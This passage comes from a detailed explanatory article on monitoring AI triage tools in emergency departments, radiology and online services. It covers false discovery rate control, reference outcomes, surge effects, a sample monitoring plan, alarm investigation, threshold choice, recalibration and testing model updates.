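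A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, the average share of alarms that are false. If the department accepts a rate of 10%, it can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts its 20 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k × 10%/20, and flags the charts with the k smallest p-values. Suppose the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.006, and the rest are above 0.1. The procedure flags all three charts, because 0.006 is below 3 × 10%/20 = 0.015. A Bonferroni correction at 10% would use a threshold of 0.005 for every chart and flag only the first two.

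This works for a scheduled quarterly review but is harder to apply to charts that run continuously, as *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) proves. If no tool has changed and the department waits for the first alarm, that alarm must be false, so all of the department's discoveries at that point are false, even if the alarm took ten years. This problem affects every chart that eventually gives a false alarm.

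One solution is to limit the error in proportion to how long monitoring lasts. If a department expects to monitor for two years and wants a false discovery rate of at most 10%, it can allow about 0.1% per week. The procedure combines CUSUM-like charts based on e-values and doesn't require the charts to be independent. This is useful in a hospital, where the same missed patient may appear on the charts for all patients, older patients and ambulance arrivals. A department can instead control the ordinary false discovery rate at all times, but according to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), the threshold may then keep rising, so a late change can take very long to detect.

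Relying on fewer charts to trigger investigations takes fewer resources. The department could let either of two charts, overall sensitivity and sensitivity among older patients, trigger an investigation by itself, and use the other 18 to help find the cause.

A manufacturer that monitors many hospitals may do better to set a separate alarm limit for each one than to use the same limit everywhere. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested CUSUM charts of the gap in error rates between groups of patients, using synthetic data for 16 diseases. False alarms and missed changes depended far more on which simulated set of patients a chart followed than on the disease. At one threshold, the 27 false alarms and seven of the eight missed changes came from different sets of patients, so changing the threshold for everyone would have reduced one kind of error and increased the other. Real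 patients may behave differently, but using simulation to set each hospital's limit from its own baseline takes little extra work.

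## Monitoring AI triage systems

The invented tool gives every arriving patient one of two marks. Real AI triage systems do three jobs, and an error means something different in each. Some suggest how urgently an emergency department should see a patient. Others, in radiology, move suspicious scans to the front of the queue or report normal ones without a radiologist. Online and telephone tools tell people at home where to seek care.

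| | Emergency department | Radiology | Online or telephone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | An urgency level, often 1 to 5 | Read this scan first, or report it as normal | Stay at home, see a family doctor, or go to hospital |
| Under-triage | A critically ill patient gets a low level | A scan showing a clot or bleed waits its turn, or the AI clears it | Someone who needs hospital care stays at home |
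| Over-triage | A patient who could safely wait goes ahead of others | A normal scan goes to the front | Someone with a cold goes to hospital |
| Usable reference outcome | Critical treatment soon after arrival, plus expert review of a sample | The radiologist's final report, plus a second reading of a sample | Hospital visits over the next few days, plus clinicians' review of a sample |
| Typical changes in patients | Winter illness, or the closure of a nearby department | A new rule about who gets a scan | More healthy but worried users |

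### Why a nurse's triage level is a poor reference

A nurse assigns every emergency department patient an urgency level on arrival, so a hospital can check how often an AI triage tool agrees with the nurse without collecting new data. Agreement doesn't prove that the tool is right, because nurses also mistriage patients.

Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, measured how often nurses under-triaged or over-triaged patients, using records of 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California from 2016 to 2020. The index ranks patients from level I (most urgent) to level V. The researchers listed treatments that point to critical illness, such as a breathing machine, and counted how many kinds of test and treatment each patient had. They counted level III patients as under-triaged if they needed one of the most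 critical treatments, and level II or III patients as over-triaged if they had fewer than two kinds of test or treatment. Clinicians who checked 200 records without seeing the computer's classification agreed with it 96% of the time.

By these definitions, nurses over-triaged 28.9% of patients and under-triaged 3.3%. They put only 65.9% of the patients who needed critical treatment in level I or II. A tool that always agreed with these nurses would therefore place about a third of these patients below level II. Under-triage was also three times as common at some departments as at others, so a tool's agreement with nurses could change from one hospital to another even if the tool itself did not. A new version of the index came out in 2023, and these rates may not apply to it.

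Nurses may also follow the tool's recommendations. Suppose that nurses working alone would assign the same triage level as the tool to 70% of patients. If they can see its recommendation and accept it in half the cases where they would have disagreed, agreement rises to 85%, although the tool is no more accurate. To avoid this, a department could ask nurses to record their own level before they see the tool's, at least for a random sample of patients.

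Tracking a triage model's agreement with nurses can still show that something has changed. In *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) scored language models against the triage levels nurses assigned at a children's hospital. They acknowledge that these levels are not a perfect gold standard and say they were testing whether a model could reproduce routine decisions.

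### Why admission depends on more than illness

Hospitals also record every admission, so admission is another convenient reference. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* describes a two-month study of nearly 50,000 visits at seven hospitals. The study compared a model's predictions of who would need admission with assessments by more than 500 nurses, and found that combining the two was not significantly more accurate than using the model alone.

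This is useful for planning beds but less useful for judging urgency. A patient with a broken hip needs a bed but can usually wait an hour, while someone with a severe allergic reaction needs an injection within minutes and may go home the same evening.

Admission depends on free beds as well as illness. Suppose a tool predicts admission for 200 patients and doctors admit 120 of them, a positive predictive value of 60%. A ward then closes, and among the next 200 similar patients, doctors send home 20 borderline cases they would have admitted before. The positive predictive value drops to 50%, although neither the tool nor the type of patient has changed. A department that uses admission as a reference should therefore record how full the hospital was each day and compare days when it was similarly full. Admission decisions also vary between doctors, and Sax and colleagues cite research that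 found a twofold variation among emergency physicians.

Critical treatment is a better reference for urgency, but crowding can distort that too. Sax and colleagues' definitions place lifesaving treatment in the most critical category only if it comes within an hour of arrival. A nurse's level II rating therefore counts as under-triage if the patient gets the treatment after 50 minutes, but as correct if a crowded department takes 70. Measured under-triage could therefore fall during a surge because treatment was slower.

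Checking a triage tool against both an expert panel and patients' later outcomes helps because the two references have different weaknesses. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* used both on one hospital's past triage notes. Its language model agreed with the expert panel about as well as expert nurses did. Judged by outcomes, it also left fewer serious cases in the non-urgent queue than the original nurse triage had. If performance against both references moves in the same direction, a change in bed numbers or in the experts' habits is a less likely explanation.

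### Emergency triage tools in live use

Few studies have measured how these tools affect patients' care. The review *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* found six published between 2020 and 2025, with 146 to 22,272 patients each. Hospitals are using the tools despite this limited evidence. Nine emergency departments in Shanghai had the same AI triage system in 2025. The study that describes them, *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, surveyed nurses about their willingness to use the system and did not measure its accuracy.

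*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) reports on a tool at three US emergency departments. The tool estimates each patient's risk of death or intensive care, of emergency surgery, and of admission. It recommends triage level 1 or 2 if the risk of death or intensive care, or of emergency surgery, is high enough. Otherwise, the chance of admission helps it choose among levels 3 to 5. The nurse sees the recommended level with an explanation and can choose another.

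The researchers compared visits in the 180 days before and the 180 days after the launch at each site, 174,648 in all. The share of patients in levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the share in level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. The median stay fell by 19 minutes, from 311 to 292, and the researchers attribute 15.6 of those minutes to the tool after adjusting for other differences. The departments also handled 9.6% more visits.

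A before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes, and the tool was launched between May 2021 and April 2023, when the pandemic was still affecting hospitals. Some of the researchers work for the tool's maker. The paper is about costs and efficiency, so it doesn't report how many of the roughly 12,000 additional patients whom nurses put in levels 4 and 5 were critically ill. A hospital that saw a shift this large would need to check how many were. It would also need a new baseline for its triage levels, since the old one would describe nurses working without the tool.

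*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports the most striking result. The study randomly assigned 18,000 adults at one emergency department to AI-supported triage, the Emergency Severity Index or the Manchester Triage System. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with AI than with the Manchester system, and the complication rate was 4.42% compared with 10.25%.

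The trial's randomization is a strength, but its results are hard to believe. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.32 to 0.47. By the usual formula, an interval that narrow requires roughly 500 deaths among the 12,000 patients in the two groups. That is about 4%, which is extremely high for a department that treats walk-in patients as well as emergencies. Other hospitals would need to repeat the trial before anyone used its figures as a baseline.

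### Emergency triage tools tested on past records

Tests on past records are much more common, but their headline figures can be a poor guide to live performance. In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (2026), Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues compared three models using seven months of visits to a hospital in Lille, France. Three senior emergency doctors set the reference triage level for each patient without knowing the outcome or the level the nurse had assigned. They initially disagreed about 155 of the 657 patients, which shows that even an expert reference is uncertain.

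The best model assigned the same triage level as the doctors for 90.0% of patients. It was right for all 526 patients in its training data but for only about half of the other 131. Combining those results gives 90%, so the reported figure probably includes the training patients. Accuracy on new patients is likely to be nearer 50%. The paper also reports that nurses did much worse than the models, which is hard to reconcile with its identical patient counts for the nurses and the expert panel at every triage level.

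The Lille patients were also an unusual group. They accounted for 0.9% of the 73,236 visits, because fewer than ten volunteer nurses recorded their conversations. The nurses probably did so at calmer times, so the study can't show how well the models would perform during a surge. Only four patients were at the most urgent level, so it also can't show how often the models would miss someone in immediate danger.

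The scoring rule can also make a model look better than it is. Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026), in *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, used 2,083 past US cases, of which 12 were level 4 and none were level 5, the least urgent. One of their measures accepts either the recorded level or one step more urgent, so putting every patient in level 2 would score 91%. On their stricter measure, which requires an exact match, several small models scored about 65% after further training. However, the case histories came from discharge notes, which doctors finish after triage, so they may contain clues that a triage nurse would not have had.

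The format of a note can change which errors a model makes. In the children's hospital study, Aljohani and colleagues gave one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the original triage notes, and it put 6% of patients below the urgency level the nurse assigned and 53% above it. With short summaries of the notes instead, it put 21% below and 31% above. A hospital that introduces a new note template should expect its balance of under-triage and over-triage to change, even with the same patients and the same model.

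### Queues and surges

Moving one patient up a queue makes others wait longer. Suppose eight people are waiting and one doctor sees a patient every 15 minutes. Moving the last person to the front saves that patient 105 minutes and adds 15 minutes to the wait of each of the other seven. The total wait is unchanged, so the move does good only if the patient moved up needed care more urgently than the others.

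This makes false alarms more harmful than they look in a two-by-two table. In the invented department's baseline quarter, about 15 patients a day who are not critically ill go ahead of everyone marked routine. The 66 critically ill patients the tool misses wait behind them in the routine queue. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* also warns that over-triage can worsen crowding and so harm other patients.

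The department should therefore monitor how long patients marked routine wait. The average can miss a few people who wait much longer than before if the tool sends many simple cases home quickly. More useful measures are the share who see a doctor within a set time and the share who give up and leave, since some of those who leave may be ill. Sax and colleagues excluded patients who left without seeing a clinician. Levin and colleagues excluded those who left before staff had decided what to do with them, but the share who left barely changed in their totals, from 2.3% before the tool to 2.2% after it.

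A surge in patients can make the same error more harmful. Suppose a nearby emergency department closes and the invented department gets 12,000 patients in a quarter instead of 10,000, with the same mix of ages and illnesses. The tool's sensitivity, specificity, positive predictive value and share of patients marked urgent all stay the same. But it now misses 79 critically ill patients instead of 66, and if the typical routine wait rises from one hour to three, those patients wait a total of 237 hours instead of 66. The accuracy charts would not show this, but the department could track it by adding up the hours that missed patients waited.

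A language model might change its recommendations because it is told that the department is busy. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 352 past visits by children. They added one phrase at a time to each case, mentioning a detail such as the family's insurance or the time of arrival, and told the models to ignore such details. They dropped one model from the comparison because it gave different answers to identical cases. Among the other nine, the share of answers that changed ranged from 5.3%, for a model the team had trained on triage cases, to 41.2%, for a larger medical model.

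When the added phrase mentioned an overnight or weekend surge, the team's own model moved 10.5% of the children to a less urgent level. The researchers call this a potential concern, since a busy night doesn't make a child less ill. But the model also moved 6.5% down when the phrase described an ordinary weekday, and it moved fewer down for overcrowding (6.0%) than for a quiet period (9.9%). The results are weak evidence that the model downgrades patients when staff are busy, but much better evidence that irrelevant words can change a child's triage level. A hospital could add pairs of cases that differ only in such a phrase to its fixed case set.

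### Software that finds clots and bleeds

AI results are easier to check routinely in radiology, because a radiologist normally reports every scan. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, recommends using the final report as a stand-in for the correct answer where possible, and recording details such as the scanner's manufacturer.

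In *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*, Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues (2026) evaluated Aidoc software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. They retrospectively analysed two years of scans from 17 facilities, using a language model to extract from each report whether the scan showed a clot. The model's answers matched those of experts on 97% of the reports the experts checked. Of 30,678 scans that doctors had ordered to look for a clot, 3,279 showed one. The software caught 86.8% of these, and 92.3% of the scans it flagged did show a clot.

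These figures probably overstate the software's accuracy slightly. A clot that both the radiologist and the software missed counts as a correct negative. The researchers also excluded nearly a quarter of the original 40,490 scans because of uncertain reports or poor images, but the software has to handle such scans in daily use.

Sensitivity varied greatly with the type of clot:

| Type of clot | Sensitivity |
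|---|---|
| Saddle (across the main branching of the lung artery) | 99.3% |
| Main or lobar arteries | 91.2% |
| Segmental arteries | 82.3% |
| Subsegmental arteries (the smallest branches) | 72.9% |
| Acute | 89.7% |
| Not acute | 65.3% |

A new referral rule could therefore change the software's overall sensitivity even if the software had no fault. In this study, 88.1% of clots were acute. If a new clinic for patients with long-standing clots reduced that share to 70%, sensitivity would fall from 86.8% to 82.4%. Encouraging doctors to scan people with milder symptoms might also lower sensitivity by bringing in more small clots.

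The share of older clots can't explain the whole gap between this result and the manufacturer's. The FDA had cleared the software after a test on 499 scans in which its sensitivity was 94.9%. By the same arithmetic, its sensitivity in the later study would have been only 89.7% even if every clot had been acute. Clot size might explain more of the gap, but the public summary of the FDA test didn't give the types of clot. The researchers also couldn't confirm that the hospitals were running the version the FDA had cleared.

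A companion tool looks for clots on scans that doctors ordered for other reasons. It caught 336 of 457 clots (73.5%). Of these patients, 91 had a first report that mentioned a definite or possible clot and then had a dedicated clot scan within 30 days, which provided a stronger reference than the report. The second scans confirmed 61 clots, and the tool had flagged 42 of them. Doctors chose who got a second scan, so these patients may not be typical.

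Researchers have applied the same approach to software that looks for bleeding in the brain. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) used several language models to check one such tool. *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* used one model to read the reports and looked for causes of the Aidoc software's false alarms. The odds of a false alarm were about seven times as high on Philips scanners, and nearly four times as high when the image contained artefacts, such as streaks.

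Flagging the right scans is only useful if someone then reads them sooner. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* covers a study of Aidoc's brain-bleed software that found no improvement in accuracy or speed. Aidoc replied that the study took place at one centre, that the tool's main role is to catch rare missed cases, and that it had updated the software since 2021. The last point is fair, but it also gives hospitals a reason to repeat such measurements after each update. They should measure the time from scan to report separately for flagged scans, unflagged normal scans, and unflagged scans that show a bleed, since patients in the last group may wait longer because of the tool.

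### When AI clears normal chest X-rays alone

The software can't be compared with the radiologist's report if no radiologist reads the scan. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses software that would issue its own report whenever it judged a chest X-ray normal. One product, made by Oxipit, has a European CE mark for this use. UK law currently prohibits autonomous reporting because a human must sign off every report.

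Every dangerous miss would be among the X-rays that the software cleared, which are the only ones no radiologist would see. A patient with a missed tumour might not come back for a year, and staff rarely report problems with medical devices. Nash and colleagues therefore suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the cleared X-rays.

A hypothetical hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays a week, of which 600 are abnormal. Studies of this kind of software report sensitivities above 99%, but specificities of only 28% to 67%. With a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 50%, the software would clear 206 X-rays a week, including six abnormal ones. If radiologists read 20 of the cleared X-rays each week, they would find about eight misses in a quarter. If sensitivity fell to 97%, they would find about 21, a noticeable increase. Without those readings, the hospital would see only that the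 software was clearing 218 X-rays a week instead of 206, and might see the lighter workload as an improvement.

The radiologists should not know which X-rays the software has cleared, or they may look less carefully. Mixing the cleared X-rays into the ordinary worklist would also address Nash and colleagues' worry that radiologists who rarely see a normal X-ray may lose confidence in recognizing one.

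The hospital has to define "normal" before the audit starts. Some studies count any long-standing change as abnormal, while others count an X-ray as normal if its only findings are minor and clinically unimportant. If the AI labels an X-ray with a healed scar as normal, that could be an error under the first definition but not the second. Older patients tend to have more of these scars, so the measured miss rate would rise with the patients' average age if radiologists used the stricter definition. Even a correctly normal X-ray may not rule out disease, so a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan whatever the X-ray shows.

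### Online and telephone triage

Online triage tools have the weakest evidence from live use, although some general practices and telephone services already depend on them. Long-term studies of patients who get online advice are hard to find, partly because the records are scattered. The practice or app company has the patient's answers, while the hospital has the outcome. The patient may also have ignored the advice.

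A service could link its records to hospital visits and admissions in the week after each assessment. A patient who followed advice to stay at home and was in intensive care two days later is probably a case the tool missed. A visit alone is weaker evidence, since some people go to hospital because they are anxious or can't get an appointment. The service also needs to follow up people who don't finish the questions, because some may have stopped to call an ambulance. Clinicians could say what they would have recommended for a random sample of patients, using the same answers but without seeing the tool's advice.

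The typical change for AI triage systems is an influx of healthy but worried users, for instance after a news story about meningitis. Suppose 50 of a tool's 1,000 weekly users need hospital care. The tool sends 45 of them to hospital, along with 95 of the others. After the story, 1,000 more people use the tool. None of them needs hospital care, but the tool sends 50 of them to hospital.

| | Before the story | After the story |
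|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Sent to hospital | 140 (14%) | 190 (9.5%) |
| Correctly sent to hospital | 45 | 45 |
| Positive predictive value | 32% | 24% |
| Missed patients | 5 | 5 |
| Missed patients per 1,000 users | 5 | 2.5 |

Five people still come to harm each week, but the rate of missed patients per user has halved. A company that reported only that rate could claim its tool had become twice as safe. Reporting sensitivity as well would avoid that impression, because it remains at 90%.

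### A monitoring plan for the invented department

The hypothetical department needs a plan that covers both accuracy and waiting. Suppose that at baseline 90% of patients marked routine see a doctor within two hours and 2% leave before seeing one. The department has set a minimum overall sensitivity of 80%. Each measure has one owner, who must review it on schedule and start an investigation if it crosses its limit.

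| Measure | Frequency | Subgroup | Limit | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | Daily | Each input | Missing for 10% of patients | IT lead |
| Share marked urgent, compared with the expected figure | Weekly | Under 65; 65 or over | 4 points away overall or under 65; 12 points at 65 or over | Data analyst |
| Share marked urgent, unadjusted | Monthly | All patients | Above 20% | Senior nurse |
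| Fixed case set | Monthly, and after any change to the tool or its data feed | Extra older patients | Any changed mark | IT lead |
| Nurses' changes from routine to urgent | Weekly | Age; main complaint | Three similar patients in a week | Senior nurse |
| Critically ill patients marked routine | As reviewers find them, on a CUSUM chart | All; 65 or over | Control limit from simulation | Emergency doctor |
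| Sensitivity, unadjusted | Quarterly | All; 65 or over | Below 80% overall, or 65% at 65 or over | Emergency doctor |
| Sensitivity, compared with the expected figure | Quarterly, using six months of data | All; 65 or over | 5 points below | Data analyst |
| Patients marked routine who see a doctor within two hours | Weekly | 65 or over; busiest days | Below 85% | Department manager |
| Patients who leave before seeing a doctor | Weekly | Patients marked routine | Above 4% | Department manager |
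| Hours that missed patients waited | Quarterly | 65 or over | Twice the baseline | Emergency doctor |

The weekly limits on the share marked urgent are three standard deviations wide, so the three charts together should give a false alarm only once every two or three years. The limits for older patients are wider because only about 150 of them arrive each week. The analyst also records the number of free beds each day and any events that could change which patients arrive, such as the start of the flu season, a closure nearby or a new ambulance rule.

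To find missed patients, the analyst takes the records of everyone marked routine and searches them for critical treatment, intensive care, death or a return within 72 hours. The emergency doctor reads each record the search finds. Each quarter, the doctor's team also reads the records of a random sample of 500 older and 250 younger patients marked routine, in case the search missed someone. At ten minutes a record, the sample takes 125 hours a quarter, and the hospital has to include that time in the rota.

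## Responding to an alarm: investigate, repair, update or withdraw

Suppose the example department's CUSUM chart for patients aged 65 or over crosses its limit. The tool now catches 65% of critically ill older patients instead of the expected 75%, so it misses about 20 more of them each quarter. Finding the cause could take weeks, so the department must first protect patients. For example, a nurse could recheck every older patient the tool marks as routine, which is about 15 people a day.

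### The order of investigation

The department can then work through six possible causes:

| Possible cause | Question | Check that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Data feed | Is the tool receiving the right data? | Counts of missing inputs; stored cases entered through a test copy of the records system |
| Tool version | Has the model, threshold or a setting changed? | Stored inputs sent straight to the model; the version log |
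| Patient mix | Are the patients different? | Observed figures compared with expected figures |
| Reference outcome | Has the way of marking the tool right or wrong changed? | Baseline records marked again with the current code and reviewers |
| Staff behaviour | Do staff act on the marks differently? | Records of treatment, and of nurses' changes to the tool's marks |
| Link between inputs and outcome | Do the same inputs now mean a different risk? | Outcomes of similar patients, once the other causes are ruled out |

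Checks of the data feed and the tool's version come first because they take hours, need no outcome data, and often lead to a repair the same day. A faulty feed can also make the patients look different in the data, and adjusting for the patient mix before checking the feed could hide the fault.

Investigators examine the link between inputs and outcome last because no single check isolates it. A new treatment, a new definition of critical illness or a broken data feed can each make the same inputs appear to carry a different risk.

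If an AI judge supplies the reference outcome, a change in the judge may have caused the alarm. Abou Mrad and colleagues say judges usually change because the developer updates the underlying model, or because someone revises the grading criteria or readjusts the judge to new clinician grades. They recommend having the judge grade a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already graded, while clinicians also review new cases.

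The investigation shouldn't stop at the first cause. Suppose the department discovers a fault in the blood pressure feed and reruns the tool on the 20 extra missed patients with the correct readings. If the tool now catches 14, the other six still need an explanation. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes a prostate cancer model that underestimated risk and gives several possible reasons. Doctors had started taking 12 tissue samples per biopsy instead of six, and pathologists had changed how they graded tumours. Ordinary medical records tended to include a family history of prostate cancer only when it was striking, whereas researchers had asked everyone in the trial used to develop the model.

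### Choosing a response

If the cause is a broken feed or an unwanted new version, the department should repair the feed or go back to the old version. Otherwise it has six options:

| Response | What it can repair | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wait and watch | Nothing, but it avoids reacting to chance | More missed patients if the fault is real |
| Change the threshold | The balance between misses and false alarms | More urgent marks than staff can handle |
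| Recalibrate | Predicted risks that are too high or too low | Building a treatment effect or a recording error into the tool |
| Retrain | Outdated links between inputs and outcome | A worse model, if recent patients are few or unusual |
| Restrict to some patients | Harm to a group the tool serves badly | Staff use it for the excluded group anyway |
| Switch off | Harm from the tool as a whole | Patients lose whatever help it gave |

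Waiting is reasonable when the gap could easily be due to chance and a delay would do little harm. The department should decide in advance how long to wait and what result would make it act sooner. Restricting the tool is often the quickest way to protect one group. In the baseline quarter, for example, the department could have used the tool only for younger patients and had nurses triage the 2,000 older ones, about 22 a day.

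### Lowering the threshold for older patients

In the quarter with 4,000 older patients, the tool had no fault, but its overall sensitivity was 78.5%, below the department's minimum of 80%. The department could lower the threshold for patients aged 65 or over, which would leave results for younger patients unchanged. Suppose the manufacturer allows this and supplies the scores behind the marks, and the department has used stored scores to estimate the tool's sensitivity and specificity at three lower thresholds.

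| Threshold for older patients | Sensitivity / specificity, 65 or over | Older patients missed | False alarms, 65 or over | Overall sensitivity | All patients marked urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 75% / 70% | 100 | 1,080 | 78.5% | 20.8% |
| Slightly lower | 80% / 63% | 80 | 1,332 | 82.3% | 23.5% |
| Lower | 85% / 55% | 60 | 1,620 | 86.2% | 26.6% |
| Much lower | 90% / 42% | 40 | 2,088 | 90.0% | 31.4% |

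Each step down in the threshold catches 20 more critically ill patients, but the number of false alarms per extra patient rises. Moving to the "slightly lower" threshold adds 12.6 false alarms for each extra patient caught, the next step adds 14.4, and the last adds 23.4. If the department would accept up to 19 false alarms to catch one more critically ill patient, it should choose the "lower" threshold.

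Staffing may rule out the "lower" threshold. It would mark 26.6% of patients urgent, about six more a day than now, and the senior nurses had set a limit of 20%. Patients the tool still missed would wait behind those marked urgent. Without more staff, the "slightly lower" threshold may be the better choice, since it meets the minimum sensitivity while marking about three more patients urgent a day.

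A new threshold doesn't make the tool better at distinguishing ill patients from well ones. It is also a poor remedy for a broken data feed, because once the feed worked again, the new threshold would cause needless false alarms.

### Recalibration and the case against doing it automatically

Recalibration corrects predicted risks without changing the rest of the model. The usual formula is

log[p_new / (1 − p_new)] = a + b × log[p_old / (1 − p_old)]

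where p_old is the tool's original prediction and p_new the corrected one. The intercept a moves all the risks up or down, and the slope b changes how spread out they are. With b = 1, an intercept of 0.10 turns a 10% risk into 10.9% and a 20% risk into 21.6%. Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, distinguish recalibration from revision, which re-estimates the effect of individual inputs, and extension, which adds new ones.

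Recalibration can change which patients a tool flags, even when it keeps them in the same order of predicted risk and so can't improve the AUC. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model that had predicted too few cancers, its sensitivity rose while its specificity and positive predictive value fell.

Recalibration is easy enough that a hospital could automate it. Swaminathan and colleagues argue against "reflexive recalibration", meaning adjusting a model without asking why its predictions are off. In their main example, researchers at Hospital A build a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Researchers at Hospital B find that its predicted risks are wrong for their patients and recalibrate it, but the cause is that the two hospitals' pathologists assess tumours differently. If Hospital A's approach is the common one, most other hospitals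 would be better off with the original model. Hospital B should also keep the original if it is about to adopt that approach.

Automatic updating can harm patients more directly when it ignores the effect of treatment. Suppose a deterioration score gives 100 patients a month a 20% risk, and any risk above 15% prompts a nurse to visit. The extra care halves the risk, so ten patients deteriorate instead of 20. An automatic routine would lower the predictions to 10% to match the observed rate. Similar patients would then no longer trigger a visit, and 20 would deteriorate the next month.

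A recording error can have a similar effect. If a coding change made the records miss half of all sepsis cases, the routine would roughly halve the predicted risks, even though just as many patients had sepsis.

Swaminathan and colleagues also object to recalibrating a model separately for every site. About 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, so most could not support their own study. If researchers learn that a model fails wherever doctors take 12 biopsy samples, every hospital can use that finding. This is a good argument for sharing explanations, but each hospital still has to monitor its own tool to detect a problem.

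Investigating also takes time. Swaminathan and colleagues describe a heart-attack model whose predictions are 20 times too low, so a patient with a 40% risk appears to have a 2% risk and goes without preventive treatment. A hospital with that model shouldn't wait months for a full explanation. It could check the data feed and the outcome definition, apply a temporary correction, and set a date for the correction to lapse unless someone has found a cause that justifies keeping it. Swaminathan and colleagues accept recalibration once someone has looked into the cause, and think that even a partial understanding helps.

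### How fast models age

The case for updating regularly is that medicine keeps changing, and each year's loss of accuracy may be too small to set off an alarm. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, measured this ageing in models that predict suicide attempts within a year of a visit. They used the records of mental health patients at Mass General Brigham in Boston and compared older models with one trained in the year of the test:

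loss = (AUC of current model − AUC of older model) / (AUC of current model − 0.5)

When they trained models on all the data available up to a given year, the average loss was 5.1% after two years and 12.1% after eight. If an up-to-date model had an AUC of 0.80, a two-year-old one would have about 0.785 and an eight-year-old one about 0.76. Some of that loss may be due to the older models having fewer years of training data rather than to their age. Models trained on a single year's data declined faster, losing more than 17% after eight years. When the team tested such models at a second health system, Duke, the loss was 11.5% after two years.

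Xiong and colleagues consider frequent retraining impractical because of the cost of expert labelling, computing and regulation. Their alternative, ADAPT, fits a model to each past period and treats mixtures of these models as possible futures, as long as the mixtures still work on recent patients. It then chooses the model with the best worst-case performance across those futures. ADAPT's losses at Mass General Brigham were 2.6% after two years and 7.7% after eight. The method assumes that the future will resemble some mixture of the past and present, which might not hold in a new pandemic.

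Other models' performance has changed little over time, or only their calibration has worsened. In a nine-year study described by Guan and colleagues, seven models for acute kidney injury continued to rank patients well, but their predicted risks became less accurate. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, found the same pattern in a score they built from a 2015 survey of US high-school students. Its AUC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860 in four later surveys up to 2023, but it overestimated the average risk in three of them. They also cite a study of suicide-risk models covering about 13.1 million later visits, in which rebuilding the model every year gave no consistent advantage.

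This evidence supports yearly review more than yearly retraining. If a model still ranks patients well, recalibration may be enough, and it needs far less data. Ma and colleagues compared the two methods using samples of the later surveys. With 250 students, of whom about 25 would have reported a suicide attempt, refitting the whole model lowered its AUC by about 0.04. Adjusting only the intercept gave better results in all 50 repetitions. With 2,000 students, the intercept adjustment met the team's standard for close calibration at least 92% of the time. The students reported past attempts, so the model was not predicting future ones, but small samples are a general problem. A hospital a tenth the size of the invented department would see only 36 critically ill patients a quarter, too few to retrain a model on one quarter's data.

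Retraining can also make a model lose what it learned from earlier patients, which Guan and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose the invented department retrained its tool after the new unit took most of its older patients. Only 500 of the 10,000 patients in the new data would be 65 or over. If the unit later closed and the older patients came back, the retrained tool might do worse with them than the previous version did.

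### Testing an update before staff see it

A fair test runs the old and new versions on the same recent patients, none of whom the developer used to train or choose the new version. Suppose the old version catches 294 of 360 critically ill patients and the new one catches 306, including 20 the old version missed, but misses eight the old version caught. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. If the department had instead tested each version on a separate group of 360 critically ill patients, chance would produce a gap at least as large as 12 patients nearly a quarter of the time.

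The department should also check who the eight lost patients are, because they might all be older. *PREDICT v3.0 outperforms v2.2 in young (25–40 years) breast cancer patients* tests two versions of a survival calculator on data from a Swedish registry. Only 2% of the patients used to develop PREDICT were under 35, so a good average result would have been weak evidence that it worked for women of that age.

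Developers often try many possible updates and propose the one with the best score. That score is usually too high because the winner has benefited from luck. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, calls an update that looks better in testing but is no better on new data a false improvement, and proposes a gate to stop such updates:

1. Divide the labelled patients into three parts.
2. Choose the best update using two parts and test it on the third. Repeat until each part has served as the test, then combine the results.
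3. Draw 20,000 random resamples of the combined results and calculate the gain in each.
4. Accept the update only if at least 95% of the resamples show a gain above a fixed margin of 0.005. The gate then makes its final choice of update using all three parts.

Sunaryono tried the gate on past data from 12 clinical tasks, making 200 decisions for each. The measure was net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

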